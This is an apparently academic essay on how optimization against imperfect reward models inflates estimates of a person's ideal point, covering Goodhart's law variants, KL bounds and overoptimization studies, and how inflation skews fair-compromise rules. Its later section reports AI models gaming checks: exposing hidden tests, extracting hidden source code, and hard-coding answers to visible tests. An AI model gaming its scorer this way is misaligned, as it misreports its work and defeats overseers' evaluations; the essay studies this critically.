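The second column gives the share of randomly chosen pairs of policies that the model ranks correctly, 1/2 + arcsin(σ/√(σ² + τ²))/π. The heart study's accuracy of about 75% would correspond to the middle row, but its model's errors may have been smaller than in that row, because some of the wrong predictions probably came from people's inconsistent answers.

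In the middle row, the estimated ideal point is 41% too high, measured from the average policy. In general, the relative excess is √(1 + τ²/σ²) − 1, which doesn't depend on the number of policies, but the excess in utility units grows as the number of policies increases.

### The value of the chosen policy and the value of the best one

To correct the overestimate, Smith and Winkler combine each estimate with prior beliefs about how good the options usually are. In the normal model, this means multiplying every score by σ²/(σ² + τ²), an adjustment called shrinkage. When σ = τ, shrinkage halves the winning score from 4.58 to 2.29, the chosen policy's average true utility.

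Picking the highest of the shrunk scores doesn't bring the bias back, provided that the prior beliefs and the error size are right. A shrunk score is the policy's expected utility given all the scores, and the choice of policy depends only on those scores, so learning which policy was chosen adds no information. The original scores were correct on average for given true utilities, but the developer doesn't know the true utilities when choosing.

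Shrinkage can change the order of the scores only if their errors differ in size. For example, with σ = 1, a policy's score of 4 shrinks to 0.8 if its error has a standard deviation of 2, while another policy's score of 3 shrinks to 2.4 if its error has a standard deviation of 0.5.

As an estimate of Ana's ideal point, however, 2.29 is too low, because the ideal point is 3.24. The shrunk score is the value of the policy that the search found, and among 1,000 policies the truly best one is usually a different one. The developer can't name a policy with an expected utility above 2.29, but can be almost certain that one of the policies is worth more than that. If r stands for all the scores together, then

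max_i E[u_i | r] ≤ E[max_i u_i | r].

The left side is the highest shrunk score. The right side is the posterior expectation of the maximum, which averages the best policy's utility over everything that could be true given the scores. If the model of utilities and errors is correct, the right side estimates the ideal point correctly on average, so it averages 3.24 in the example.

But estimating the expected maximum requires knowing how the errors for different policies are related. Suppose that, given the scores, two policies have expected utilities of 2.0 and 1.8, and the remaining uncertainty about each has a standard deviation of 0.7. The highest shrunk score is 2.0 however the errors are related. The expected maximum is about 2.3 if the errors are independent, 2.0 if they always move together (since the first policy is then always better), and about 2.5 if they always move in opposite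 directions. The differences can be much larger with many policies. If 1,000 policies all had the same expected utility and the same standard deviation of 0.7, the best would exceed that expected utility by 2.3 on average if the errors were independent, and by nothing if they moved together. The developer therefore needs the joint distribution of the errors, not just a separate error bar for each policy.

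Berman and colleagues find that estimates of the winning treatment's value and the truly better treatment's value can need different corrections. They simulated experiments with two treatments whose true averages differed by a fifth of a standard deviation. For the winning treatment, they recommend choosing the winner with one half of the data, measuring it with the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. For the truly better treatment, they recommend a bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much the maximum overstates the value. If the two treatments differ a lot, the uncorrected estimate is the least biased for both purposes, because noise rarely decides which treatment wins.

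The ideal point counts the best policy even if nobody can find it, so the correct answer for Ana is 3.24. One could object to this definition and argue that 2.29 is more relevant to her. Nobody can tell which policy is worth 3.24 to her, so the AI couldn't deliberately have given her more than 2.29.

### Errors in unfamiliar regions

In the normal model, errors are equally large for every policy, so a developer who measures them on a sample of policies also knows how large they are for the policy with the highest prediction. In practice, the search may find a policy unlike any that the person judged, and the preference model may be much less accurate for that policy.

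Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate the two problems in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their regressional type, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. The optimizer's curse is an example, and they argue that this happens with any inexact measure. In their extremal type, selection leads to cases where the measure and the goal are related differently than in the cases people observed.

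Suppose the AI can plant Ana's wood at any density up to 1,000 trees per acre, but she has only judged woods with up to 200. Her utility is 0 for bare land, 3.6 for 100 trees per acre, and 6.4 for 200. The reward model fits a straight line that adds 3.2 for every 100 trees, which is never off by more than 0.4 in this range. Her actual utility peaks at 10 with 500 trees per acre and falls back to 0 at 1,000, where she can no longer walk through the wood. The search picks 1,000 trees per acre because the model predicts a utility of 32 there, although her true ideal point is 10 and the chosen policy gives her a utility of 0.

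Shrinkage hardly helps here. The model's errors on the woods Ana judged were tiny compared with the differences between those woods, so a developer who estimated τ from those errors would reduce the score by only a few percent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares the two types of Goodhart's law to interpolation and extrapolation. It describes the regressional type as seemingly the easiest to overcome with Bayesian methods, and the extremal type as harder to anticipate.

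Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal type into two cases. In the first, model insufficiency, the fitted relationship is too simple, as with Ana's wood. Her answers contain a hint of the problem, because the second hundred trees added less than the first, and a model that allowed for curvature could have captured this. In the second, a change in regime, a model that is exactly right for everything observed becomes wrong beyond some boundary. Their example is an instrument that reads too low above the wind speeds it was designed for. The developer cannot learn about one side of such a boundary by collecting more answers from the other.

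Unfamiliar policies can also make the search choose badly when the model overrates and underrates them equally often, because the search picks the overrated ones. Take 1,000 familiar policies with σ = 1 and τ = 0.5. The highest score averages 3.6, and the policy with that score has an average true utility of 2.9. Now add ten unfamiliar policies whose true utilities have the same distribution, but whose errors have a standard deviation of 10. One of these ten gets the highest score about 99% of the time. The highest score then averages about 15.5, but the chosen policy's true utility averages about 0.2. A developer who knew the size of the new errors could divide those ten scores by about 100, and the search would again pick a familiar policy. But the developer usually has answers only about familiar policies, which don't show how large the errors are for unfamiliar ones.

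There is evidence that real reward models have this problem. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, pushing the score higher eventually lowered the true reward. Normal errors of constant size can't explain this, because under the normal model a policy with a higher score always has a higher expected true utility. Gao and colleagues think extremal errors were mainly responsible. They suggest, for instance, that if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model might learn to score longer answers higher without limit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such failures, gives the same explanation. Strong optimization leads to outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, and superficial features then dominate the score.

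Manheim and Garrabrant also describe causal and adversarial types. In the causal type, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. If Ana preferred woods with birdsong because birdsong is a sign of old trees, an AI could raise the score by installing loudspeakers. In the adversarial type, someone with other goals exploits the measure, for instance by proposing plans designed to score well under Ana's model. Both types can occur without random error in the model, so correcting for the optimizer's curse doesn't prevent them.

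### Heavy-tailed errors

The normal model also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when they are not. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, or formally if

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

Normal distributions don't satisfy this condition. Power laws, in which the probability falls like x^(−k), do.

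If true utilities and errors are both normal with standard deviation 1, the most likely explanation for a policy's score of 10 is a utility of 5 and an error of 5. This is about 70 billion times as likely as a utility of 0 and an error of 10, because one deviation of 10 is far rarer than two of 5. If instead the probability density of large errors falls only as the fourth power of their size, a utility of 0 and an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as 5 and 5. The policy's expected true utility is then about 0.4, compared with 5 under normal errors. For a score of 20 it is only about 0.2, so among very high scores, expected true utility falls as the score rises.

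Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that utility and error are independent, and consider the average utility of policies whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error has a heavy enough tail and utility has a lighter one, this average approaches that of an unselected policy as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and utility has no upper limit, the average grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, likewise finds only a weak form of Goodhart's law for normal errors. When errors follow a power law and have a heavier tail than the goal, it finds that the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure.

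Heavy-tailed errors also increase the inflation. The largest of 1,000 independent normal errors with standard deviation 1 averages 3.24. If the errors instead follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation, the largest error averages about 8. The highest score averages at least that much, while Ana's ideal point is still 3.24.

An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this. About 82% of these heavy-tailed errors are smaller than 1 in absolute value, compared with 68% of the normal ones. The heavy-tailed model is therefore more accurate on typical policies, even though it gives a far worse estimate of the maximum.

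Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models, one small and one medium-sized. When the medium-sized model scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the scores were approximately normal. Its scores for random strings of text were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text reached only about 2.2, compared with 0.3 for the chat model's usual output. The researchers take this as evidence that the errors are light-tailed too, although the scores include true utility as well as error. Their positive results also assume that errors are independent of utility, which they think is probably false of real errors, and they warn that future reward models may have heavier tails. They tested scores for short texts, and the errors in predicting how much someone would value a long-term policy could be distributed quite differently.

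## How the estimate rises with the strength of the optimizer

When errors are light-tailed, the highest score still rises as the search gets longer, but more slowly than with heavy-tailed errors. If the scores of an AI's responses follow a normal distribution, the highest of 10 scores is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million is on average 4.9 above it. The developer's estimate therefore depends on how long the search ran, even though Ana's true ideal point is the same for both searches.

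Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates, n, raises the average highest score by less than the one before. Going from 10 to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations, and going from 100,000 to a million adds 0.47. But the average has no upper limit, since for large n it is close to √(2 log n). The developer can stop when a longer search adds too little to justify its cost, but that stopping point depends on the price of computing, not on Ana's preferences.

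Limiting the scale would stop the estimate from growing, but it would not make the estimate more accurate. Suppose the developer rescales all scores to a range from 0 to 10, and a strange enough response can score close to 10 on each person's model. A long search then ends near 10 for both Ana and Ben, regardless of what the AI can do for them.

### What a KL budget allows

Developers often measure how hard they have optimized by the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, as stated earlier, and the derivation is short. Let a response's rank U be the share of π₀'s responses that score lower. For a random response from π₀, U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density nU^(n−1), so best-of-n makes a response of rank U that many times as likely as π₀ does. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor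 over the responses that best-of-n keeps. Since log U averages −1/n for these responses, the divergence is

log n + (n − 1) E[log U] = log n − (n − 1)/n.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) treats the formula as an upper bound that is exact only under some assumptions. Ties make the true divergence smaller. For example, if an AI has only two equally likely responses, its divergence from its starting policy can't exceed log 2, about 0.7, however many candidates it draws.

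The divergence in turn limits how far the average score can rise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove this in a few lines. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores under π₀, and assume that the scores are normal. A standard inequality from information theory holds for any policy π and any function f of the response:

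E_π[f] ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E_π₀[e^f].

Take f = t(r − μ), where t is any positive number. The last term is then t²σ²/2. If the divergence is at most K, dividing by t gives

E_π[r] − μ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This is true for every positive t, and the right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

E_π[r] − μ ≤ σ√(2K).

Exponential tilting produces the policy that reaches this limit exactly. It multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(tr), which raises the mean of a normal distribution by tσ², or σ√(2K) for the t above. The same policy is the theoretical optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Best-of-n comes close to the limit, as the following table shows in standard deviations above the mean.

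| Candidates | KL divergence K | Average highest score | Limit √(2K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.85 | 4.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 4.86 | 5.06 |

The same limit applies to true utility if σ is the standard deviation of true utility under π₀. In the earlier case, utilities and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, so scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. With a budget of 2, tilting raises the average score by 2.83 and average true utility by 1.41, while the best policy within that budget raises average true utility by 2. With a budget of 8, all three gains double. The estimated gain is still 41% higher than the best policy within the budget can achieve, but the error in utility units grows from 0.83 to 1.66.

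These results depend on extreme scores being rare. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that a limit proportional to √K holds if scores under the starting policy are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme scores are at least as rare as under some normal distribution. Without this condition, a small divergence from π₀ can allow an enormous rise in the average score. Suppose a score above x has probability 1/x³ for every x of at least 1. A policy that behaves like π₀ 99% of the time, and otherwise picks a response with a score above 10,000, raises the average score by about 150, yet its divergence from π₀ is only 0.22. For normal scores with the same standard deviation, that divergence would allow a rise of only 0.6. Random sampling would need about a trillion draws to find such a response, but a search that adjusts the AI's parameters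 might find one sooner.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact expression for the gain from the optimal policy under a KL penalty. If β is the strength of the penalty, as before, the average score rises by

β [KL(π ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π)].

The paper also shows how to estimate this rise from samples of π₀ and their scores. In principle, a developer could use this method to plot Ana's estimated ideal point against β before training anything, but the plot would not show which β gives the right answer.

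### True reward peaks while the score climbs

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as optimization continues. Using human judges throughout would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers used these labels to train proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score as the true reward.

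Gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. With d = √KL and the starting policy's reward set to 0, they fitted these curves to the gold reward R:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

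They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, but it appeared to become roughly proportional to d. If it equals sd for some constant s, the overvaluation under best-of-n is

(s − a)d + bd².

Gao and colleagues attribute the first term to regressional errors, which include the optimizer's curse, and the second mostly to extremal errors in unfamiliar regions. The second term grows with the square of d, so it eventually outweighs the first. Larger proxies had a smaller b. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance, and hardly anyone will answer that many questions.

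Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and also to go past the peak. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' curves looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. If a developer used best-of-n for Ana and reinforcement learning for Ben with the same KL budget, the two estimates would therefore reflect different amounts of optimization.

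*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold reward, found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the AI directly on comparisons. Wang and colleagues report that reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score did better on validation tests than models that answer directly. That advantage shrank and often reversed once developers optimized against the reasoning models.

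Wang and colleagues call the eventual decline in quality a structural guarantee. That seems too strong, since normally distributed errors of constant size don't cause a decline. But Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, which could make the problem worse.

### A law for data and optimization together

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their mathematical model, the AI has many possible responses, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, and the AI's policy may diverge from the starting policy by at most K. The true gain over the starting policy is then at most

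σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first part of the minimum is the KL bound given above, and the second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because rewards are independent, the comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the expected reward of an unjudged response is the average. On average, at most 2pM of the judged responses are relevant to the prompt. Even with access to their exact rewards, a policy could do no better than pick the best one, or an unjudged response if all of them were below average. For N independent normal draws, the expected maximum is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and the added 1 in the formula covers the option of an unjudged response. The bound holds however the reward model is fitted, and whether or not the labels contain noise.

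Aouad and colleagues also give a method that comes within a constant factor of the bound. The developer picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which gives a complete ranking if the answers are noise-free. The AI then picks the highest-ranked relevant response within the KL budget. For very large datasets and budgets, the method's gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. The gap is wider at realistic sizes. With p = 1 and no limit on K, 300,000 comparisons can rank 774 responses, and the best of these averages 3.2σ, compared with an upper bound of 5.2σ.

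Their experiments follow the design of Gao and colleagues with newer models. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, mostly from real users of a chatbot comparison site, a language model wrote 600 responses, which the researchers divided into 300 pairs. They varied the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They tested the proxies on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. They repeated this with exponential tilting.

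According to the theory, with enough optimization the peak should grow in proportion to √log M. The researchers fitted straight lines to the peak reward of ten 0.6B proxies, using four different functions of M as the horizontal axis. With best-of-n and noise-free labels, the share of the variance that each explained was

| Function of M | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
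| M | 0.571 |

The peak clearly grows much more slowly than the amount of data, but for this proxy the experiment can't distinguish √log M from log M, because the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, a straight line in log M stays close to √log M, with a gap of at most about 4% of √log M's total rise. With noisy labels, log M fits slightly better, but not significantly. For the 1.7B and 4B proxies with noise-free labels, √log M fits significantly better than the alternatives, with R² between 0.970 and 0.989. When noise changed about a third of the labels, R² for the 0.6B and 1.7B proxies was between 0.947 and 0.963.

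The fitted lines have a free slope and intercept, so they test how the peak grows with M but not the numerical value of the bound. The gold scores weren't exactly normal. For the four prompts the researchers examined, low scores were more spread out than high ones. The experiments used no human judgments. The researchers found the best n for each proxy by looking at gold rewards on the test prompts. To do the same for Ana, a developer would already have to know how much she values each response, which is what the model is meant to estimate.

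### One person's answers

The bound can be calculated for a single person, though this goes well beyond what the experiments tested. Suppose the developer learns about Ana only from her own comparisons, and p = 1, so that every response she judged is always relevant. The table shows the bound on her true gain, where σ is now the standard deviation of her true utility under the starting policy. The last two columns show the budget beyond which more optimization can't raise the bound.

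| Comparisons | Bound on true gain | KL budget | Equivalent best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.3σ | 2.7 | 40 |
| 22 | 2.8σ | 3.8 | 121 |
| 100 | 3.3σ | 5.3 | 545 |
| 300,000 | 5.2σ | 13.3 | 1.6 million |

The first two rows use the median numbers of usable comparisons per person in Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Increasing the comparisons 3,000-fold, from 100 to 300,000, raises the bound by less than 60%. With 100 comparisons and p = 0.1, the bound would be only 2.5σ.

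The value a developer can actually achieve is lower. With 100 comparisons chosen in advance, the all-pairs method ranks 14 responses, and the best of these averages 1.7σ. A knockout tournament does better because each comparison depends on earlier answers. If Ana always answers consistently, it finds the best of 101 responses with 100 comparisons, and that response averages 2.5σ.

The model's score can still rise past best-of-545. Suppose the search continues to a million candidates per situation and the model's scores have the same spread as Ana's true utilities. The highest score then averages 4.9σ, but the policy found can't be worth more than 3.3σ, so the score overstates its value by at least 1.6σ on average.

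But the bound applies to the policy the search finds, and Ana's ideal point can be higher. Suppose those million candidates were the only responses the AI could give, and their utilities were independent and normally distributed. The best one would be worth 4.9σ on average, the same as the highest score. The search shortfall would then equal the overvaluation, so the estimated ideal point would be correct by coincidence. If the model's scores were spread 20% more widely, the estimate would be 5.8σ, almost one standard deviation too high. The spread of the model's scores therefore determines how high the estimate goes, even though the amount of data limits how good the policy found can be.

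The weakest assumption in this calculation is independence. In the heart study, six weights determined a person's utility for every possible allocation, so each answer gave some information about all six. The bound for 40 comparisons would be 3.0σ, but 40 answers could in principle identify a far better allocation. Similarly, if Ana likes one kind of wood, she will probably like similar ones. Other people's comparisons also help to the extent that their tastes resemble hers. The bound is most relevant to policies unlike any that Ana or similar people have judged, which a strong search tends to find.

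### More capable agents and sudden falls

Besides searching longer or moving further from the starting policy, optimizing harder can mean using a more capable AI, but the evidence on that is less consistent. Gao and colleagues compared only two language models, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

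Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used a much wider range of agent sizes and found a stronger effect. They trained agents on four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed reward functions and varied the agents' size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five it fell abruptly at a certain size.

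In one case the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal was to keep average travel time short, but the agent's reward was the average speed of the cars. Small agents merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger agents stopped on the slip road and never merged, so the many cars already on the motorway kept their speed. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average travel time because the stopped car never arrived.

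Greater capability didn't always do harm. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and treated the game's normal score as the true reward. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane from moving.

A strong correlation between the flawed reward and the true one didn't prevent the falls. In most of the cases examined, the two were still positively correlated, even for fully trained agents. Some falls were abrupt, so a developer can't rely on a smooth curve fitted to weaker agents. Even if Ana approves of every policy found so far, she might dislike what a slightly more capable AI finds next.

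### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence comes mostly from programming, where automatic tests replace the reward model. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by submitting code that revealed the hidden tests or by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's result depends almost entirely on how one scores those attempts.

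| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup, although it notes that the wording of instructions can affect such rates. The scorer counted the exploits as successes, and when METR counted them as failures instead, the estimate fell by a factor of more than 20. An estimated ideal point has the same weakness if the optimizer finds a policy that gets its score by exploiting the reward model. That estimate is also harder to correct, because a policy that exploits a model of Ana's taste needn't break any rule that a reviewer could check.

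In comparisons between models, more capable ones don't always exploit scorers more. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where models use tools to complete tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 88.5% of the time and never used an exploit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate of exploits, at 13.9%.

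Training may explain more of these differences than capability does. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that DeepSeek-V3, on which R1-Zero is based, had a rate of only 0.6% on the same benchmark. R1-Zero differs mainly in having had additional reinforcement learning. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence from a single model family and does not infer a general effect of scale.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more as puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi became harder. This makes the encouraging results for newer models harder to interpret. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that models that solve more problems generally cheat less, but it can't rule out that they cheat just as often on problems that are hard enough for them. A model may also be too weak to cheat. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a size threshold in one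 training environment, where a model with 1.5 billion parameters was below the threshold and rarely exploited the scorer.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of capability from the effect of search. Coding agents were given 30 large tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run a set of visible tests that checked each feature alone. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The gap between the two pass rates measures how much the visible score overstates the quality of the program. In an extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

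Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests, but the more capable models had smaller gaps. Repeatedly revising the program, however, didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often became worse as the search went on. The gap grew with the size of the task. Among the worst tenth of runs, it was about 27 percentage points larger for every tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

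Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but part of it may come from agents that tried to build a working program and failed to connect its parts. The cause hardly matters for an ideal point, because the recorded score is too high either way. Zhao and colleagues could measure the gap because they had written the hidden tests in advance. The closest equivalent for a policy that no one has carried out is to describe its results to Ana and ask her to judge them, but she may judge the description differently from the actual results.

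## What an inflated ideal point does to the compromise

If the developer overestimates Ana's ideal point, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her too much and relative utilitarianism gives her too little.

### One error under four rules

Suppose the AI can give Ana a utility of a and Ben a utility of b whenever a² + b² = 1. On a graph, these outcomes form a quarter circle. Both ideal points are 1 and both lower anchors are 0. The situation is symmetric, so each of the four rules below gives both people about 0.71.

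Now suppose the search finds a policy that Ana's model scores at 1.5, and the developer records this as her ideal point. The developer then discards the policy, and all the other scores are correct. The compromise becomes:

| Rule | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Relative utilitarianism | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Nash | 0.71 | 0.71 |

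The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both people the same fraction of their ideal points, so it now requires a/1.5 = b, which means Ana must get 1.5 times Ben's utility. According to the developer's figures, both get 55% of their maximum, but Ana actually gets 83% of her true maximum.

Relative utilitarianism divides Ana's utility by her ideal point, so it now maximizes a/1.5 + b. A unit of her utility counts for two thirds as much as a unit of Ben's, so the AI gives up some of her utility to increase his.

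The third rule minimizes the larger of the two people's regrets, where a person's regret is their ideal point minus the utility they get. Ana's regret is 1.5 − a and Ben's is 1 − b, so the two are equal when a = b + 0.5. This moves the outcome further than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does, because Ana must now get 0.5 more than Ben, whereas the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her only 0.5b more. Nash's rule maximizes ab, which doesn't contain an ideal point, so its outcome stays the same.

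Johannes Treutlein points out in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that any efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum of utilities. The correct compromise here weights Ana and Ben equally. With the inflated estimate, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution effectively weights Ana's utility 1.5 times as much as Ben's, and the regret rule 2.2 times as much. Smaller errors have smaller effects. An overestimate of 10% gives Ana 0.74 and Ben 0.67 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and Ana 0.67 and Ben 0.74 under relative utilitarianism.

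These errors mostly move utility from one person to the other. Under both the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and relative utilitarianism, the sum of the two utilities falls only from 1.41 to 1.39. Under relative utilitarianism, this loss is limited in general. If the developer overestimates Ana's ideal point by a factor k, each policy's estimated score lies between its correct score and 1/k of that score. The policy with the highest estimated score therefore has a correct score of at least 1/k of the maximum. This limits the loss in the total, but not the loss to either person individually.

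### When everyone's estimate is too high

Suppose the developer estimates both ideal points as 1.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution then requires a/1.5 = b/1.5, or a = b. Relative utilitarianism maximizes (a + b)/1.5, which is largest where a + b is largest. Both rules again give each person 0.71. Inflating every ideal point by the same factor leaves the compromise unchanged for any number of people. The only remaining mistake is that the developer reports Ana and Ben as each getting 47% of their maximum instead of 71%.

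Inflated ideal points distort the compromise only when the inflation differs between people. With two people, only the ratio of the factors matters, so overestimating Ana's ideal point by a factor of 3 and Ben's by a factor of 2 has the same effect as overestimating only Ana's by a factor of 1.5.

The factor has to apply to the distance from the lower anchor, not to the ideal point. For example, suppose both ideal points are 50, and the lower anchor is 0 for Ana and 40 for Ben. Raising both ideal points by 20% stretches Ana's range from 50 to 60 but doubles Ben's from 10 to 20. If relative utilitarianism uses the worst policy as its lower anchor, that anchor is also distorted, because a search for the lowest score tends to find a policy that the model underrates. In the normal model of errors described earlier, this underrating stretches the lower half of the range by the same factor as the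 upper half.

Under the regret rule, by contrast, adding the same amount to everyone's ideal point doesn't change the choice, but multiplying everyone's ideal point by the same factor can. If Ana's ideal point is 10 and Ben's is 50, overestimating both by 20% adds 2 to Ana's regret and 10 to Ben's.

When several people want the same thing, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can depend on the largest overestimate among their ideal points. Suppose Ana and Carla share a goal, Ben has another, and the AI has one unit of benefit to divide between the two goals. Each person's true ideal point is 1. Under the version of the rule that maximizes the smallest fraction of an ideal point anyone receives, each goal should get half. If the developer estimates Ana's ideal point as 1.5, her goal gets 0.6, even though the estimate for Carla is correct. If a hundred people shared Ana's goal, the highest of their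 estimated ideal points would determine its share. Treutlein uses a similar example to criticize the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for ignoring how many people share a goal. Estimation errors make the number matter, but only because a larger group is more likely to include a large overestimate.

### When the overrated policy is also a candidate

In the quarter-circle example, the developer discards the overrated policy after using it to estimate the ideal point. If the AI can also choose that policy, the error can hurt both people, and it can also change the result under Nash's rule.

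In the land example, the wood is worth 10 to Ana and 0 to Ben, mixed planting is worth 9 and 20, and the farm 0 and 50. With these values, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Ana 6 and Ben 30, and Nash's gives them 7.5 and 25. Suppose Ana's model wrongly scores the wood at 14 but scores the other two policies correctly. The results of Nash's rule and relative utilitarianism don't change, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution shifts to about 7.2 for Ana and 25.9 for Ben.

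If the model scores the wood above 15 for Ana, all three rules go wrong, because lotteries between the wood and the farm look better than mixed planting. At a score of 16, a fair coin toss between the wood and the farm appears to give Ana 8 and Ben 25. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution chooses this toss because each person appears to get half of their maximum. But the toss is worth only 5 to Ana, so both do worse than under the correct solution. Nash's rule chooses the same toss because 8 × 25 is 200, more than the 187.5 of its correct choice. Ana loses 2.5 as a result, and Ben loses nothing. Under relative utilitarianism, mixed planting drops from 1.3 to 0.96, while the wood and the farm each score 1. The AI then picks the wood, the farm or a lottery between them instead of mixed planting, which served both people fairly well.

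Treutlein notes that Nash's solution changes continuously with the set of attainable utilities, which makes it somewhat robust to small mistakes in describing the problem. But continuity only guarantees that the apparent utilities change gradually. As the wood's score passes 15, Ana's apparent utility under Nash's rule stays close to 7.5, while her true utility drops from 7.5 to 5.

### Whose ideal point is likely to be inflated more

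In the normal model, the estimate is √(1 + τ²/σ²) times the true ideal point, where τ is the typical size of the reward model's errors for that person and σ measures how much the policies really differ for them. If τ/σ is the same for everyone, the factor cancels and the compromise doesn't change. The effect on the compromise therefore depends on whose errors are large relative to the real differences between policies.

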